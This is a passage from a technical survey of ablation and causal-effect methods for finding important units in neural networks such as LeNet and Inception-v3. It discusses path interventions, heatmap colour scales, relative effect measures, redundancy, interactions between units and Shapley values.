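Ahmad and colleagues checked whether the algorithm selects different units depending on how strongly it weakens the connections. They ran it 1,000 times with different values of β, the factor by which a unit's outgoing weights are multiplied. They raised the central value from 0.01 to 0.5, one step every ten runs, and in each run drew β at random within 0.01 of that value. The test covered ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and the tiny ConvNeXt, but not LeNet. Of the units that the algorithm selected at least once, it selected 98% to 100% in every run. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the signals in their graphs are trustworthy and that the choice between removing and weakening a connection makes little difference.

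For the last hidden layer, however, much of this result follows from simple algebra. Effects there are proportional to the fraction of the signal removed, so weakening the connections multiplies every effect in the layer, and its standard deviation, by 1 − β. For the invented neuron, β = 0.5 gives a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the one-sample t is still −25, and the comparison with other neurons in the layer doesn't change either. Only the comparison of two separate samples would depend on β, because the effect would halve while the variation between images stayed the same, changing the statistic from −1.8 to about −0.9.

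The result is more informative about the earlier layers, where halving a signal can have no effect even though removing it has a large one. Such thresholds evidently changed few of the selections. But in a ReLU network, the effects in these layers are also proportional to 1 − β as long as weakening a unit doesn't switch any later unit on or off, so some of this stability is automatic too. The experiment varied only β, so it doesn't show whether other images or a retrained network would yield the same critical units.

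### A simplified model of the filters

Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, fitted simpler causal models to LeNet-5, VGG19 and ResNet-32, all trained on CIFAR-10, and intervened on those models instead of the networks themselves. They wanted to avoid ablation tests that require retraining the network after every removal. That objection doesn't apply to measuring an ATE, which requires no retraining.

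Their model has one variable per filter, the Frobenius norm of that filter's output map, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. They used linear regression to predict each filter's norm from the norms in the layer before it. Some of the data came from runs in which they set a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero, so that the regressions would also cover interventions. To estimate a filter's importance, they set its norm to zero in the fitted model and calculated how much the model's accuracy fell.

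As a check, they classified the images using only the fitted equations.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| LeNet-5 | 70.6% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 72.7% |

Narendra and colleagues call these accuracies reasonable and satisfactory, but a faithful model should also reproduce the network's mistakes. The model of LeNet-5 is right 12.4 percentage points more often than the network, so the two must disagree on at least 12.4% of the images. For ResNet-32, the disagreement is at least 19.7%. Even the close match for VGG19 is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two classifiers with these accuracies could be wrong on entirely different images and disagree on as many as 18.8% of the images.

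Equations that are accurate individually can still form an inaccurate model when chained together. In another version, Narendra and colleagues reduced each map to a single yes or no, depending on whether its norm was below a threshold. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted these values with an average accuracy of 98.7%. But when the equations were chained together, the model classified images less accurately than random guessing. Presumably the errors accumulated from layer to layer, and the yes-or-no values had lost too much information.

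The most direct way to check the filter rankings would be to remove the same filters from the real network and compare the results, but the paper does not report doing this. In a network as small as LeNet, those removals take seconds, so a fitted model would save little time and add its own errors. Such a model could be more useful for exploring many combinations of filters in a large network.

### Intervals that allow for repeated checks

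Asiaee works with the original network and concentrates on the uncertainty of the measurements. His method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, applies to any experiment that yields a score between 0 and 1 for each combination of an input and an intervention. If one fixes the number of trials n in advance, the true mean lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the observed mean with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 and 100 trials, the margin is 0.14. With a Bonferroni correction for 84 units, it is 0.20. These margins are wide because the formula takes no account of how much the scores actually vary.

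The formula also fails if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often one looks. The more efficient kind is based on betting. For each possible value of the mean, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that value after every trial. If the value is correct, there is at most a 5% chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units, so the method rules out every value for which it does. It rules out wrong values sooner when the scores vary little.

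Asiaee tested the method on a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units. He made reduced versions that kept 256 of the second-layer units, replaced some of the activations with those from another image, and recorded how often the original and reduced networks still predicted the same digit. When each retained unit's activation had a 10% chance of being replaced, the version that kept the units with the most variable activations agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. The betting method needed 64 trials to certify an agreement of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler confidence sequence. At a replacement probability of 50%, the agreement fell to 68.9%, and he could not certify any of the reduced networks at 90%.

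These experiments tested whole reduced networks, so they don't show how many images are needed to estimate the ATE of each unit in LeNet. The simplest guarantees also require bounded scores, and logits are unbounded. One can clip extreme effects, which changes the average, or use related methods that require more assumptions. Asiaee also points out that the method can certify an estimate but not the choice of measure, so a precise interval for a path-selected effect would not show whether the total effect has the opposite sign.

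The Bonferroni correction assumes that the experimenter has decided in advance which effects to measure, but in the algorithm of Ahmad and colleagues, the connections cut in fc1 depend on the results from fc2. If the same images are used for both layers, chance features of those images influence both the choice of connections and the measured effects. Using new images for each layer would solve this problem, because the connections would be chosen before the new measurements. MNIST has enough images for this. Dividing the roughly 6,000 training images of a digit among LeNet's four hidden layers would leave about 1,500 for each, 15 times as many as in the published timing test.

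## Reading a layer-by-layer heatmap of effects

The LeNet heatmap that Ahmad and colleagues published has three panels, for the digits 3, 7 and 8. In each panel, each column is a layer and each cell is a unit. The colour of a cell gives the unit's ATE, averaged over images of that panel's digit. A negative cell in the panel for 7 therefore marks a unit whose removal lowers the logit for 7 on images of a 7.

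The vertical axis only counts units, so the conv1 column is 6 cells tall and the fc2 column is 84. With the usual 120 neurons in fc1, the grid for the four hidden layers has 480 positions, but only 226 of them belong to a unit. The other 254 are empty because the other three layers have fewer units than fc1. Plotting programs need a rectangular table, and if the programmer fills the gaps with zeros, the gaps get the same colour as units with no effect. Marking the gaps as missing and drawing them in grey avoids this confusion.

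A unit's row is just its number in the program. Swapping two fc1 neurons along with all their weights swaps two cells of the heatmap but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A cluster of dark cells in one column therefore has no meaning, and neither does a horizontal streak through several columns. For example, the supplement lists unit 34 as critical for the digit 3 in both fc1 and fc2, but these are different neurons that happen to have the same number.

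Rows match across panels if all three come from the same trained network. Row 34 of fc2, for example, is the same neuron in the panels for 3 and 8, though its colour may differ because the images and the logit differ. If the heatmap follows the paper's definition of a treatment effect, the intervention also differs in the layers below fc2, because the algorithm cuts only connections to units that are critical for the panel's digit. According to the lists in the supplement, a conv1 channel loses its connections to eight of the 16 conv2 channels in the panel for 3, but to only four in the panel for 8. A conv1 channel could therefore be paler in the panel for 8 simply because the intervention removed less of its signal.

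### Colour ranges

Each of the three panels has its own ATE label, and neither version of the caption mentions a common colour range. If the ranges differ, the same colour stands for different effects in different panels. For example, if the colours ran from −4 to +4 in the panel for 3 and from −2 to +2 in the panel for 8, an effect of −2 would get a medium shade in the first and the strongest shade in the second. Without a stated common range, readers can see which units stand out within each panel, but they can't judge whether a unit matters more for a 3 than for an 8.

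By default, many plotting programs stretch the colours from the smallest to the largest value in each panel. Some cell therefore gets the strongest colour even if every effect in the panel is tiny. The neutral colour can also fall away from zero. If the effects run from −6 to +2, the middle of the scale is −2, so a unit with an effect of −1 gets a colour that most readers would take for a positive effect. A range that extends equally far on both sides of zero keeps the neutral colour at zero.

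One extreme unit can also make the other effects hard to see. If a conv1 channel has an effect of −10 and the scale runs from −10 to +10, a neuron with an effect of −0.12 is practically colourless. Capping the colour scale at, say, −2 and +2 makes the smaller effects visible, but readers need to know that the darkest cells may represent effects far beyond the cap.

Even with a common range, one panel can be darker than another just because its digit has a larger mean logit. The ATEs of fc2 add up to minus the mean logit, apart from the bias. If the mean logit is 14 for one digit and 7 for another, the effects for the first digit are about twice as large in total, even if each neuron supplies the same fraction of both logits. Dividing the effects by the mean logit would remove this difference, but it causes another problem.

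### Two captions and a division

Ahmad and colleagues describe the colours as "relative ATE values w.r.t the original outputs" in their 2023 preprint and as "the change of model's outputs" in the 2024 version. In both versions, the equation for the treatment effect is a plain difference, with no division. The preprint also calls this difference a "relative change", but the 2024 version drops "relative" there too. Most likely, "relative" only meant that they measured the change from the intact network, and the colours show plain differences. However, neither version gives a formula for the colour bar, so the values could also be fractions of the original outputs.

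The numbers behind the figure would settle the matter. With z̄ for the mean logit and b for its bias, the raw ATEs of fc2 add up to −(z̄ − b). Dividing each one by z̄ gives

sum of relative effects = −(z̄ − b)/z̄ = −1 + b/z̄

The fc2 column would therefore add up to about −100% for every digit on a relative scale, as long as the bias is small compared with the mean logit. On a raw scale, it would add up to roughly minus the mean logit, which is likely to differ between digits.

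The distinction matters because a relative effect depends on the level of the logits, which doesn't affect the predictions. In the earlier example with four images of class A, removing h1 has an ATE of −2 on logit A, whose mean is 2.5, so the relative effect is −80%. Adding 10 to the biases of both classes leaves every probability, every prediction and the ATE unchanged, but it raises the mean of logit A to 12.5 and shrinks the relative effect to −16%.

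| Constant added to every logit | Mean of logit A | ATE of h1 | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −2 | −80% |
| +10 | 12.5 | −2 | −16% |
| −2 | 0.5 | −2 | −400% |
| −3 | −0.5 | −2 | +400% |

In the last row, the mean logit is negative, which flips the sign of the relative effect and makes a unit that raises the logit look harmful. With a constant of −2.5, the mean is zero, so the relative effect is undefined.

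Dividing by the mean logit preserves the order of the ATEs within a panel as long as the mean is positive, because every ATE is divided by the same number. The percentages are harder to interpret, because training does not fix the level of the logits, so two networks with identical predictions can have very different relative effects.

"Relative" is ambiguous in a second way. One can divide the average effect by the average logit, as above, or divide the effect by the logit on each image and then average the ratios. Averaging the ratios gives −95% instead of −80% for h1, and −29% instead of −40% for h2. This method gives extra weight to images with low logits.

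### Denominators in which the constant cancels

A relative effect is still useful if the denominator is itself a difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses such an effect for a language model that completes a sentence with one of two names. The outcome is the difference between the two names' logits, which averages about 3.5 before any intervention, and the effect is the fraction by which an intervention reduces this difference. For example, a reduction from 3.5 to 0.7 is an effect of 80%. Adding 10 to every logit would change neither the difference nor the percentage.

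This measure becomes unstable when the original difference is small. In the four-image example, logit A is 1.5 higher than logit B on two images and 0.5 lower on the other two, so the average margin is only 0.5. The ATE of h2 on the margin is −1, or −200% of that average.

Another possible denominator is the effect of a second intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the average gain from an intervention on a language model by the average gain from a much more extensive one, which replaces an internal state with its correct value after every remaining block. The score is 0 if the first intervention produces no average gain and 1 if its average gain equals that of the more extensive one.

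Removing all 84 neurons at once is a natural reference for LeNet's last hidden layer. This leaves only the bias, so the reference effect is −(z̄ − b). Dividing a neuron's ATE by this effect gives the neuron's share of what the layer adds to the logit. In the small example, z̄ is 2.5 and b is 0.25, so the shares are 89% for h1, 44% for h2 and −33% for h3, which add up to 100%. Adding 10 to the biases raises z̄ and b equally, so the shares don't change. The shares don't measure whether a neuron also raises the other logits, which is why h1 has the largest share even though it never affects a decision.

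*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses "relative" in a third sense that addresses this. It compares how much an intervention shifts the correct answer's logit with how much it shifts the average logit of the four possible answers. This is meant to find components that support the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, which the correct answer's logit alone would not reveal. For an image of a 7, one could subtract the average change in all ten logits from the change in the logit for 7, which would cancel any shift common to all of them.

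### Which scale for which comparison

The same effect looks different on each scale. For example, suppose an fc2 neuron has an ATE of −0.5. The mean logit is 10.5 and the bias is 0.5, so removing the whole layer would have an effect of −10. Across images, the intact logit has a standard deviation of 2, and the neuron's effects have a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest effect in the layer is −1.5.

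| Scale | Calculation | Value | After adding 10 to all logits | After doubling all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −0.5 | −0.5 | Unchanged | −1 |
| Relative to the mean logit | −0.5/10.5 | −4.8% | −2.4% | Unchanged |
| Share of the layer's effect | −0.5/−10 | 5% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Standardised by the logit's spread | −0.5/2 | −0.25 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Standardised by the effect's spread | −0.5/0.2 | −2.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
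| Per layer | −0.5/1.5 | −0.33 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Raw effects are best for comparing units on one logit of one network, but they work poorly for comparing networks because some networks produce larger logits than others. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that language models often differ in this way and reports probabilities alongside logits partly for that reason. Dividing by the mean logit corrects for a difference in scale, as when one network's logits are all twice as large as another's, but not for a difference in level.

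Dividing an effect by the standard deviation of the intact logit shows how large the effect is compared with the ordinary variation between images. The neuron's −0.25 is a quarter of a standard deviation. Standardised effects can be compared between networks and between digits, but only if the images were chosen in a similar way. The logit for 7 varies much more over images of all ten digits than over sevens alone, so the same raw effect would give a smaller standardised effect on the wider set.

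Standardising the effect by its own spread instead measures how consistent the effect is from image to image. It is unsuitable for colouring a heatmap of fc2, because a neuron's outgoing weight cancels out there, as it does in the significance test.

Per-layer scaling divides each effect by the largest one in its layer. This makes every column easy to read and preserves the ranking within it, but removes differences in effect size between layers. The largest effect in each layer appears at full color strength, whether it is −6 or −0.06.

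Thresholds are also sensitive to the choice of scale. *What is Missing?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, discards channels with a negative contribution to a class and counts a channel as important if its share of the class's total is at least 5%. It calculates contributions from gradients, not by removing channels. In a layer like fc2, where the average share is 1.2%, a 5% cut-off would select only neurons with at least four times the average. In conv1, where the average share is 17%, a channel well below average could still pass.

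### A sixth of a layer against an 84th

Raw colours are also hard to compare across columns because the layers differ in size. Removing one conv1 channel takes away a sixth of the layer's output, a map of 784 numbers for each image, while removing one fc2 neuron takes away a single number, an 84th of that layer's output. We would therefore expect stronger colours in conv1 even if both layers were equally important.

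Some methods divide a fixed total among a layer's units, so the average per unit depends on how many units the layer has. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies one such method, Integrated Gradients, to ResNet-50. The method adds up gradients along a path, and its results for a layer sum to the output. Adding up the contributions at all positions of a channel's map gives one value per channel. If the total were 10 in every layer of LeNet, the average contribution would be 1.67 for a conv1 channel and 0.12 for an fc2 neuron, a ratio of 14 to 1 that comes entirely from the number of units. Ablation effects in the earlier layers have no such fixed total, so their ratio could be larger or smaller.

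It is fairer to compare the effects of removing the same fraction of each layer. One conv1 channel is a sixth of its layer, and a sixth of fc2 is 14 neurons, so one can remove 14 random fc2 neurons many times and compare the average effect with that of removing one conv1 channel. In fc2, the neurons' effects on the logit add up, so if the whole layer's effect is −10, 14 random neurons have an average effect of −1.67. In that case, losing a sixth of conv1 does more damage than losing a sixth of fc2 only if removing a typical conv1 channel lowers the logit by more than 1.67.

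Removing entire layers would not help to rank them. LeNet has no connections that skip a layer, so all information about the image passes through each of the four hidden layers in turn. Silencing any one of them leaves the later layers with only their biases, and the network gives the same ten logits for every image. In a network with skip connections, such as ResNet, some information can bypass a silenced layer, so comparing layers this way makes more sense there.

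The selective cuts also remove different fractions of each unit's connections. In the graph for 3, a conv1 channel loses half of its outgoing weights, a conv2 channel 7% and an fc1 neuron 15%. In the graph for 8, they lose 25%, 10% and 17%. An fc2 neuron loses its whole contribution to the logit. Two columns with equally strong colours therefore show the effects of cuts that differ greatly in size.

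### Critical units for 3 and 8

The algorithm selects critical units by the significance of their effects, not the size, so colour alone does not identify them. In fc2, a faintly coloured neuron can be critical if its effect is consistent. Ahmad and colleagues list the critical units for 3 and 8 in their supplement, but not for 7. The percentages and expected overlaps below are calculated from these two lists and the standard layer sizes.

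| Layer (units) | Critical for 3 | Critical for 8 | Critical for both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (6) | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) | 3 | 1.5 |
| conv2 (16) | 8 (50%) | 4 (25%) | 4 | 2 |
| fc1 (120) | 8 (7%) | 12 (10%) | 3 | 0.8 |
| fc2 (84) | 13 (15%) | 14 (17%) | 5 | 2.2 |

There are 32 critical units for the digit 3 and 33 for the digit 8, or about one hidden unit in seven. The share is much higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. But a channel is a larger piece of its layer than a neuron is, so removing one is more likely to have an effect that a test can detect, and the higher share doesn't show that the convolutional layers are more important. The counts also depend on the number of images and, below fc2, on which connections the algorithm cuts, so the smaller number of critical conv2 channels for 8 doesn't mean that an 8 is simpler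 to recognise.

The digits 3 and 8 share more critical units than expected by chance. Picking 13 of the 84 fc2 neurons at random for one digit and 14 for the other would give an expected overlap of 13 × 14/84, or about 2.2 neurons, but the actual overlap is 5. In conv1 the same three channels are critical for both digits, and in conv2 all four channels that are critical for 8 are also critical for 3.

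In each layer, the probability of an overlap at least this large by chance is between 3% and 5%. The four results are not independent, because the selection in each layer depends on the one above. The calculation also assumes that every unit is equally likely to be critical, which is doubtful because a neuron that never responds to either digit cannot be critical for them. If only half of the fc2 neurons responded to these digits, the expected overlap would be 13 × 14/42, or 4.3, and an actual overlap of 5 would be unremarkable.

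The units shared by 3 and 8 may reflect the digits' similar shape, since a 3 resembles the right half of an 8, or they may be units that respond to most digits. The data cover only two digits and one trained network, and they fit both explanations. Testing them would require the lists for all ten digits. If 3 and 8 shared more units than dissimilar pairs such as 3 and 1, that would support the first explanation. If every pair shared about as many, the second would be more likely.

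One can also test whether shared units matter for both classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* reports such a test for both speech and music. In the speech test, silencing 22 neurons of an audio model that were specific to both angry and happy speech had a clearer effect on those two classes than silencing 22 random neurons. The equivalent for LeNet would be to silence the five fc2 neurons that are critical for both digits (31, 47, 70, 71 and 80) and compare the damage to the classification of 3s and 8s with the damage from silencing five random fc2 neurons.

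### What to put in the caption

A heatmap's caption would resolve most of these uncertainties if it stated the intervention, the outcome, the inputs, the sample size, the scale and the spread. The 2024 caption mentions "path interventions" but doesn't specify which connections they cut. It describes the outcome as the model's outputs, and only the main text explains that these are the values before softmax. The caption gives the class of the inputs but not their number. The timing test used 100 images, but the heatmap may have used a different number.

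The outcome needs particular care because it can change which cells stand out. Zhang and Nanda restored activations at individual words of a sentence in GPT-2 XL, a language model, and drew heatmaps of the effects of these same interventions on probability and on the logit difference. The effects at the last word of the sentence's subject were much more prominent with probability. Their ratio for this prominence was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference, or 1.74 and 0.77 when they altered the sentences in another way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows a similar contrast in GPT-2 medium, where a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability. A reader who saw only the probabilities might conclude that something special happens in that layer.

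A cell's colour can show the average effect but not its spread, so the spread has to be shown separately. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), which removes channels from an image classifier, gives 95% bootstrap intervals for its results. To compute an interval, a program repeatedly draws a random sample of images, allowing repeats, that is the same size as the original set, and calculates the average for each sample. The interval contains the middle 95% of these averages. The study also removes channels in 50 random orders as a baseline. For a heatmap of LeNet, one could print a second heatmap of standard deviations or hatch the cells whose interval includes zero.

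A caption for a panel of total effects might then read as follows, with invented numbers:

"Each cell shows the mean change in the logit for 7 when one unit's output is set to zero (logit without the unit minus intact logit; the intact mean is 10.5). Each mean is over 1,000 test images of a 7, including misclassified ones. Colours run from −4 to +4 in all panels, and grey marks positions without a unit. The 95% bootstrap interval is at most ±0.15 for any unit."

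## Redundant and interacting units

A unit can carry a signal that a class depends on and still have an effect of zero if another unit carries the same signal. Leavitt and Morcos warn that because removing any one of several such units has little effect, researchers could conclude that what the units have in common doesn't matter. They think this may be one reason studies of class-selective units disagree.

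Two small networks illustrate how single removals can understate or overstate the importance of a pair of units. In both, the units h1 and h2 have activation 1 and the output is 1. The first network computes min(1, h1 + h2), which two ReLU neurons can build as

ReLU(h1 + h2) − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

Removing either unit leaves the output at 1 − 0 = 1, so each has an effect of 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0. The second network, ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), is the earlier example in which the single effects add up to twice the joint effect.

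Measuring the interaction between two units requires the output V in all four on/off combinations:

interaction = V(both on) − V(only h1 on) − V(only h2 on) + V(both off)

This equals the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects.

| Output | h1 removed | h2 removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (h1 + h2)/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
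| ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the first row, either unit alone is enough to produce the output. In the middle row, each unit supplies half of the output whatever the other does. In the last row, both units are needed.

The first pattern extends to larger groups. If the output is min(1, h1 + … + h10) and all ten activations are 1, removing any nine units leaves the output unchanged. An engineer who measured the ten effects separately and then deleted every unit with an effect of zero would delete all ten, and the output would fall to 0.

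Two studies use the word "redundancy" for opposite patterns. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), a study of a language model, uses it for joint removals that do more damage than the single effects suggest, as in the first network. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for joint removals that do less, which happened with all 20 pairs of related features in the biological model it describes. In that model the damage from the separate removals overlaps, whereas in the first network the units' contributions overlap.

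### Interactions in logits and in decisions

Two neurons in LeNet's fc2 never interact in their effect on a logit, because the logit is a weighted sum of their activations. If removing one of them doesn't change the logit for 7 on any image in a set, that neuron adds nothing to the logit on those images.

The same two neurons can still interact in their effect on decisions. If each adds 2 to the logit for 7 and nothing to the others, then on an image of a 7 where that logit is 3 above its closest rival, removing either neuron leaves a margin of 1 and the right answer, while removing both leaves a margin of −1 and causes an error, as in the first network. On an image of a 7 with a margin of 1, removing either neuron or both causes the same error, as in the second network. An interaction in accuracy therefore depends partly on how close the images are to the decision boundary, and removing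 either of two units can leave accuracy unchanged while removing both lowers it, even if the units detect different things.

Units in the layers below fc2 can interact on the logit as well.

### Removing units in pairs

Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from the 20-unit first layer of their digit network and looked for pairs whose joint removal reduced accuracy by more than the two single removals combined. Units 4 and 16 had the largest excess. The network recognised more than half of the 6s after the removal of either unit 12 or unit 19, but not after the removal of both. Joint removal can also raise accuracy by more than the single removals combined. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on 5s by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points separately.

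Meyes and colleagues conclude that some pairs of units represent the same features redundantly. Redundancy would explain the losses, but they could also occur if two units detected different parts of a 6 and both added to its margin. Measuring the interaction on the logits could distinguish between these explanations. An interaction close to zero would mean that the units add separate evidence and look redundant only because of the decision threshold.

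LeNet's 226 hidden units form 25,425 pairs. Testing all of them on 100 images would take 2.5 million runs, or about 43 minutes at the speed of the published LeNet experiment. Testing every group of three would take more than two days.

A small group of neurons can be tested in every on/off combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) did this for six neurons linked to the word "an" before a vowel. The study switched off the other neurons of the same type in six layers, except for a set it kept on, and ran all 64 combinations of the six. Removing any one of them left the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions between 0.06 and 0.07, so the group could tolerate losing any single neuron. Another group in the same model, which copies earlier text, was much less redundant, since removing one neuron raised the divergence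 from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Removing units one after another

Cumulative ablation removes units in a fixed order without restoring them. Amjad and colleagues preferred it to single removals because most networks have far more units than necessary, so removing one often has almost no effect. They trained 35 networks on CIFAR-10 with each training method, using hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how much their activations varied or by how much information the activations carried about the class.

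Their results include one layer with many idle neurons and another with many redundant ones. In the third layer, only about 70 neurons were active. Removing these destroyed the classification, while removing all of the other 180 or so had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed before the network could no longer classify. Many of those neurons carried a useful signal that the network didn't need for full accuracy.

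Activations help to distinguish idle units from redundant ones. A unit that outputs zero on every image is idle. In networks trained on pictures of clothing, Amjad and colleagues could remove the 50 lowest-ranked of 100 second-layer neurons with almost no loss. They attribute this to redundancy because the outputs of the neurons in that layer varied from image to image and carried information about the class.

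Ranking units by how much each one's activation reveals about the class can also mislead. Amjad and colleagues describe two on/off units that individually carry no information about the class, although the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Any such ranking puts both at the bottom, but if all four combinations are equally common, fixing one unit at zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

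In VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters with similar weights, which makes it more likely that a filter and its substitutes are removed together. Removing 25% of a layer's filters did significantly more damage than removing 10% in several layers, but one late layer was almost unaffected by the increase. Meyes and colleagues suggest that other filters, in the same layer or elsewhere, represent the same features as the removed ones.

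They also retrained the damaged network. When they removed 25% of the filters in one of the two most sensitive layers, one epoch of retraining brought top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) back to within one percentage point of its original value. When they removed about 80%, it still recovered to within four points. But retraining changes the weights, so this recovery shows what the remaining filters can learn, not what they were already contributing.

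*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studies InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. The model stopped perceiving an object properly only after losing 8% to 26% of the 239,616 neurons in its vision encoder. In the component that passes the encoder's output to the language model, losing 0.33% to 1.63% was enough. The high figure for the encoder suggests redundancy, but it could also mean the ranking didn't put the most important neurons first.

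Rankings by single effects are also a poor guide to which parts are sufficient on their own. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this in models of a fly's visual system, each with 604 connections. The study kept the connections with the largest single effects, set the rest to zero and checked whether the model still detected the direction of motion, with roughly the right strength, in at least six of eight clips. Passing this test required keeping a median of 320 top-ranked connections, more than half of the total.

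### Averaging over every order

The result of cumulative ablation depends on the order. In the first network, whichever unit one removes first has an effect of 0, and the second has an effect of −1. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's reward among its members, averages over all possible orders. For two units, it is

Shapley value of h1 = ½ [V(both on) − V(only h2 on)] + ½ [V(only h1 on) − V(both off)]

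A positive Shapley value marks a helpful unit, unlike a positive ATE. The value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 in the first network and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 in the second. It is also 0.5 in the network that averages the two activations. The Shapley value is therefore the same for two units that can replace each other as for two that are useless alone.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, give a proof that explains why. It splits the output into a part for each possible group of units, and the Shapley value divides each part equally among the group's members. With two units, this means

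Shapley value of h1 = V(only h1 on) − V(both off) + ½ × interaction

The first network gives 1 − 0.5 and the second gives 0 + 0.5, so both values are 0.5. The value includes the interaction, but one can't recover the interaction from the value alone.

Unlike single removals, this method gives redundant units some credit. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters, using accuracy as V. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of images and did not retrain the network. Computing exact values is infeasible even for LeNet, whose 226 hidden units have about 10⁶⁸ possible subsets, so they sampled random orders. They stopped following an order once accuracy fell below a threshold, and they took further samples only for filters whose membership in the top 100 was still uncertain.

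Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also compared rankings for four classes, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy on a class more effectively than removing those with the largest individual effects.

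That comparison probably makes single removals look worse than they are. Ghorbani and Zou used only 25 images per class to compute the class-specific values. If they used the same images for the single removals, each effect would be a multiple of four percentage points, and most of the 17,216 filters would presumably tie at zero. Measuring the effect of each single removal on a logit would avoid this problem, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from accounting for interactions.

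Redundant filters may also get much less credit in a large network than the value of 0.5 suggests. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins it, so a filter can get credit only if it is among roughly the first 10% removed. If two filters are perfect substitutes, one gets credit only if the other has already been removed, so both must be in the first 10%, which happens in about 1% of removal orders. Each is the later of the two in half of these, so each gets credit in about 0.5% of orders, compared with about 10% for an equally useful filter without a substitute.

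The calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, but their figures of 3,000 orders and at most about 1,500 removals per order give only about 4.5 million evaluations, each on 128 images. For LeNet, 1,000 random orders on 100 images would take 22.6 million runs, or about six hours at the published speed.

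Ghorbani and Zou also tested whether training can make a network more redundant. They trained two copies of SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to classify faces by gender, one with dropout, which switches off random filters during training. The dropout version was slightly less accurate (95% instead of 98%), but it tolerated the loss of almost half its filters when they removed the least valuable first. Removing the 30 most valuable filters still ruined its accuracy.

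### Do path interventions help?

In a 2023 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues cite *Neuron Shapley* for the problem that importance measures are sensitive to correlations between neurons. They claim that causal inference and path interventions mitigate this problem, but no experiment in the main text tests the claim.

If a unit is merely active on the same images as an influential one, removing it changes nothing, so any intervention correctly gives it an effect of zero. The effects of redundant units are harder to measure because the algorithm cuts the connections of only one source unit at a time, so any unit that can substitute for it keeps working.

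In the first network, p = ReLU(h1 + h2) and q = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), and the output is p − q = 2 − 1 = 1. Removing p lowers the output by 2 and removing q raises it by 1, so p is critical and q is harmful. The algorithm then cuts only the connection from h1 to p. This lowers p to 1 and leaves q at 1, so the output falls to 0. h1 therefore gets an effect of −1, as does h2 by symmetry, and both count as critical. The path intervention detects two units that single removals miss, but their effects add up to twice the joint effect and don't show that either unit could replace the other.

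With a different construction, the algorithm misses both units. Let r = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) and let the output be 1 − r. The four on/off combinations give the same outputs as before. But r is zero in the intact network, so removing it has no effect and the algorithm doesn't select it. The connections from h1 and h2 to r therefore stay in place, and both units get an effect of zero. The algorithm's results therefore depend on how training happened to build the function.

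This kind of redundancy requires neurons like q and r. As h1 + h2 grows, a ReLU neuron's output can level off only at zero, so the ceiling at 1 requires another neuron with a negative weight. In fc2, the algorithm never selects neurons with a negative weight to the logit.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* recommends removing a direction (a fixed combination of activations) instead of a single unit. In its language model, removing one unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of information. The study attributes this to many other units carrying the same feature. If h1 and h2 are always equal, removing their shared direction means subtracting their mean from each, which sets both to zero. This single intervention reduces the first network's output to 0. The method avoids testing every pair of units,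 but it requires knowing the direction in advance.

### Compensation in later layers

Removing h1 from the first network leaves h2 at 1, because units in the same layer don't influence each other. Later layers, however, can compensate for a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 1,209 factual prompts.

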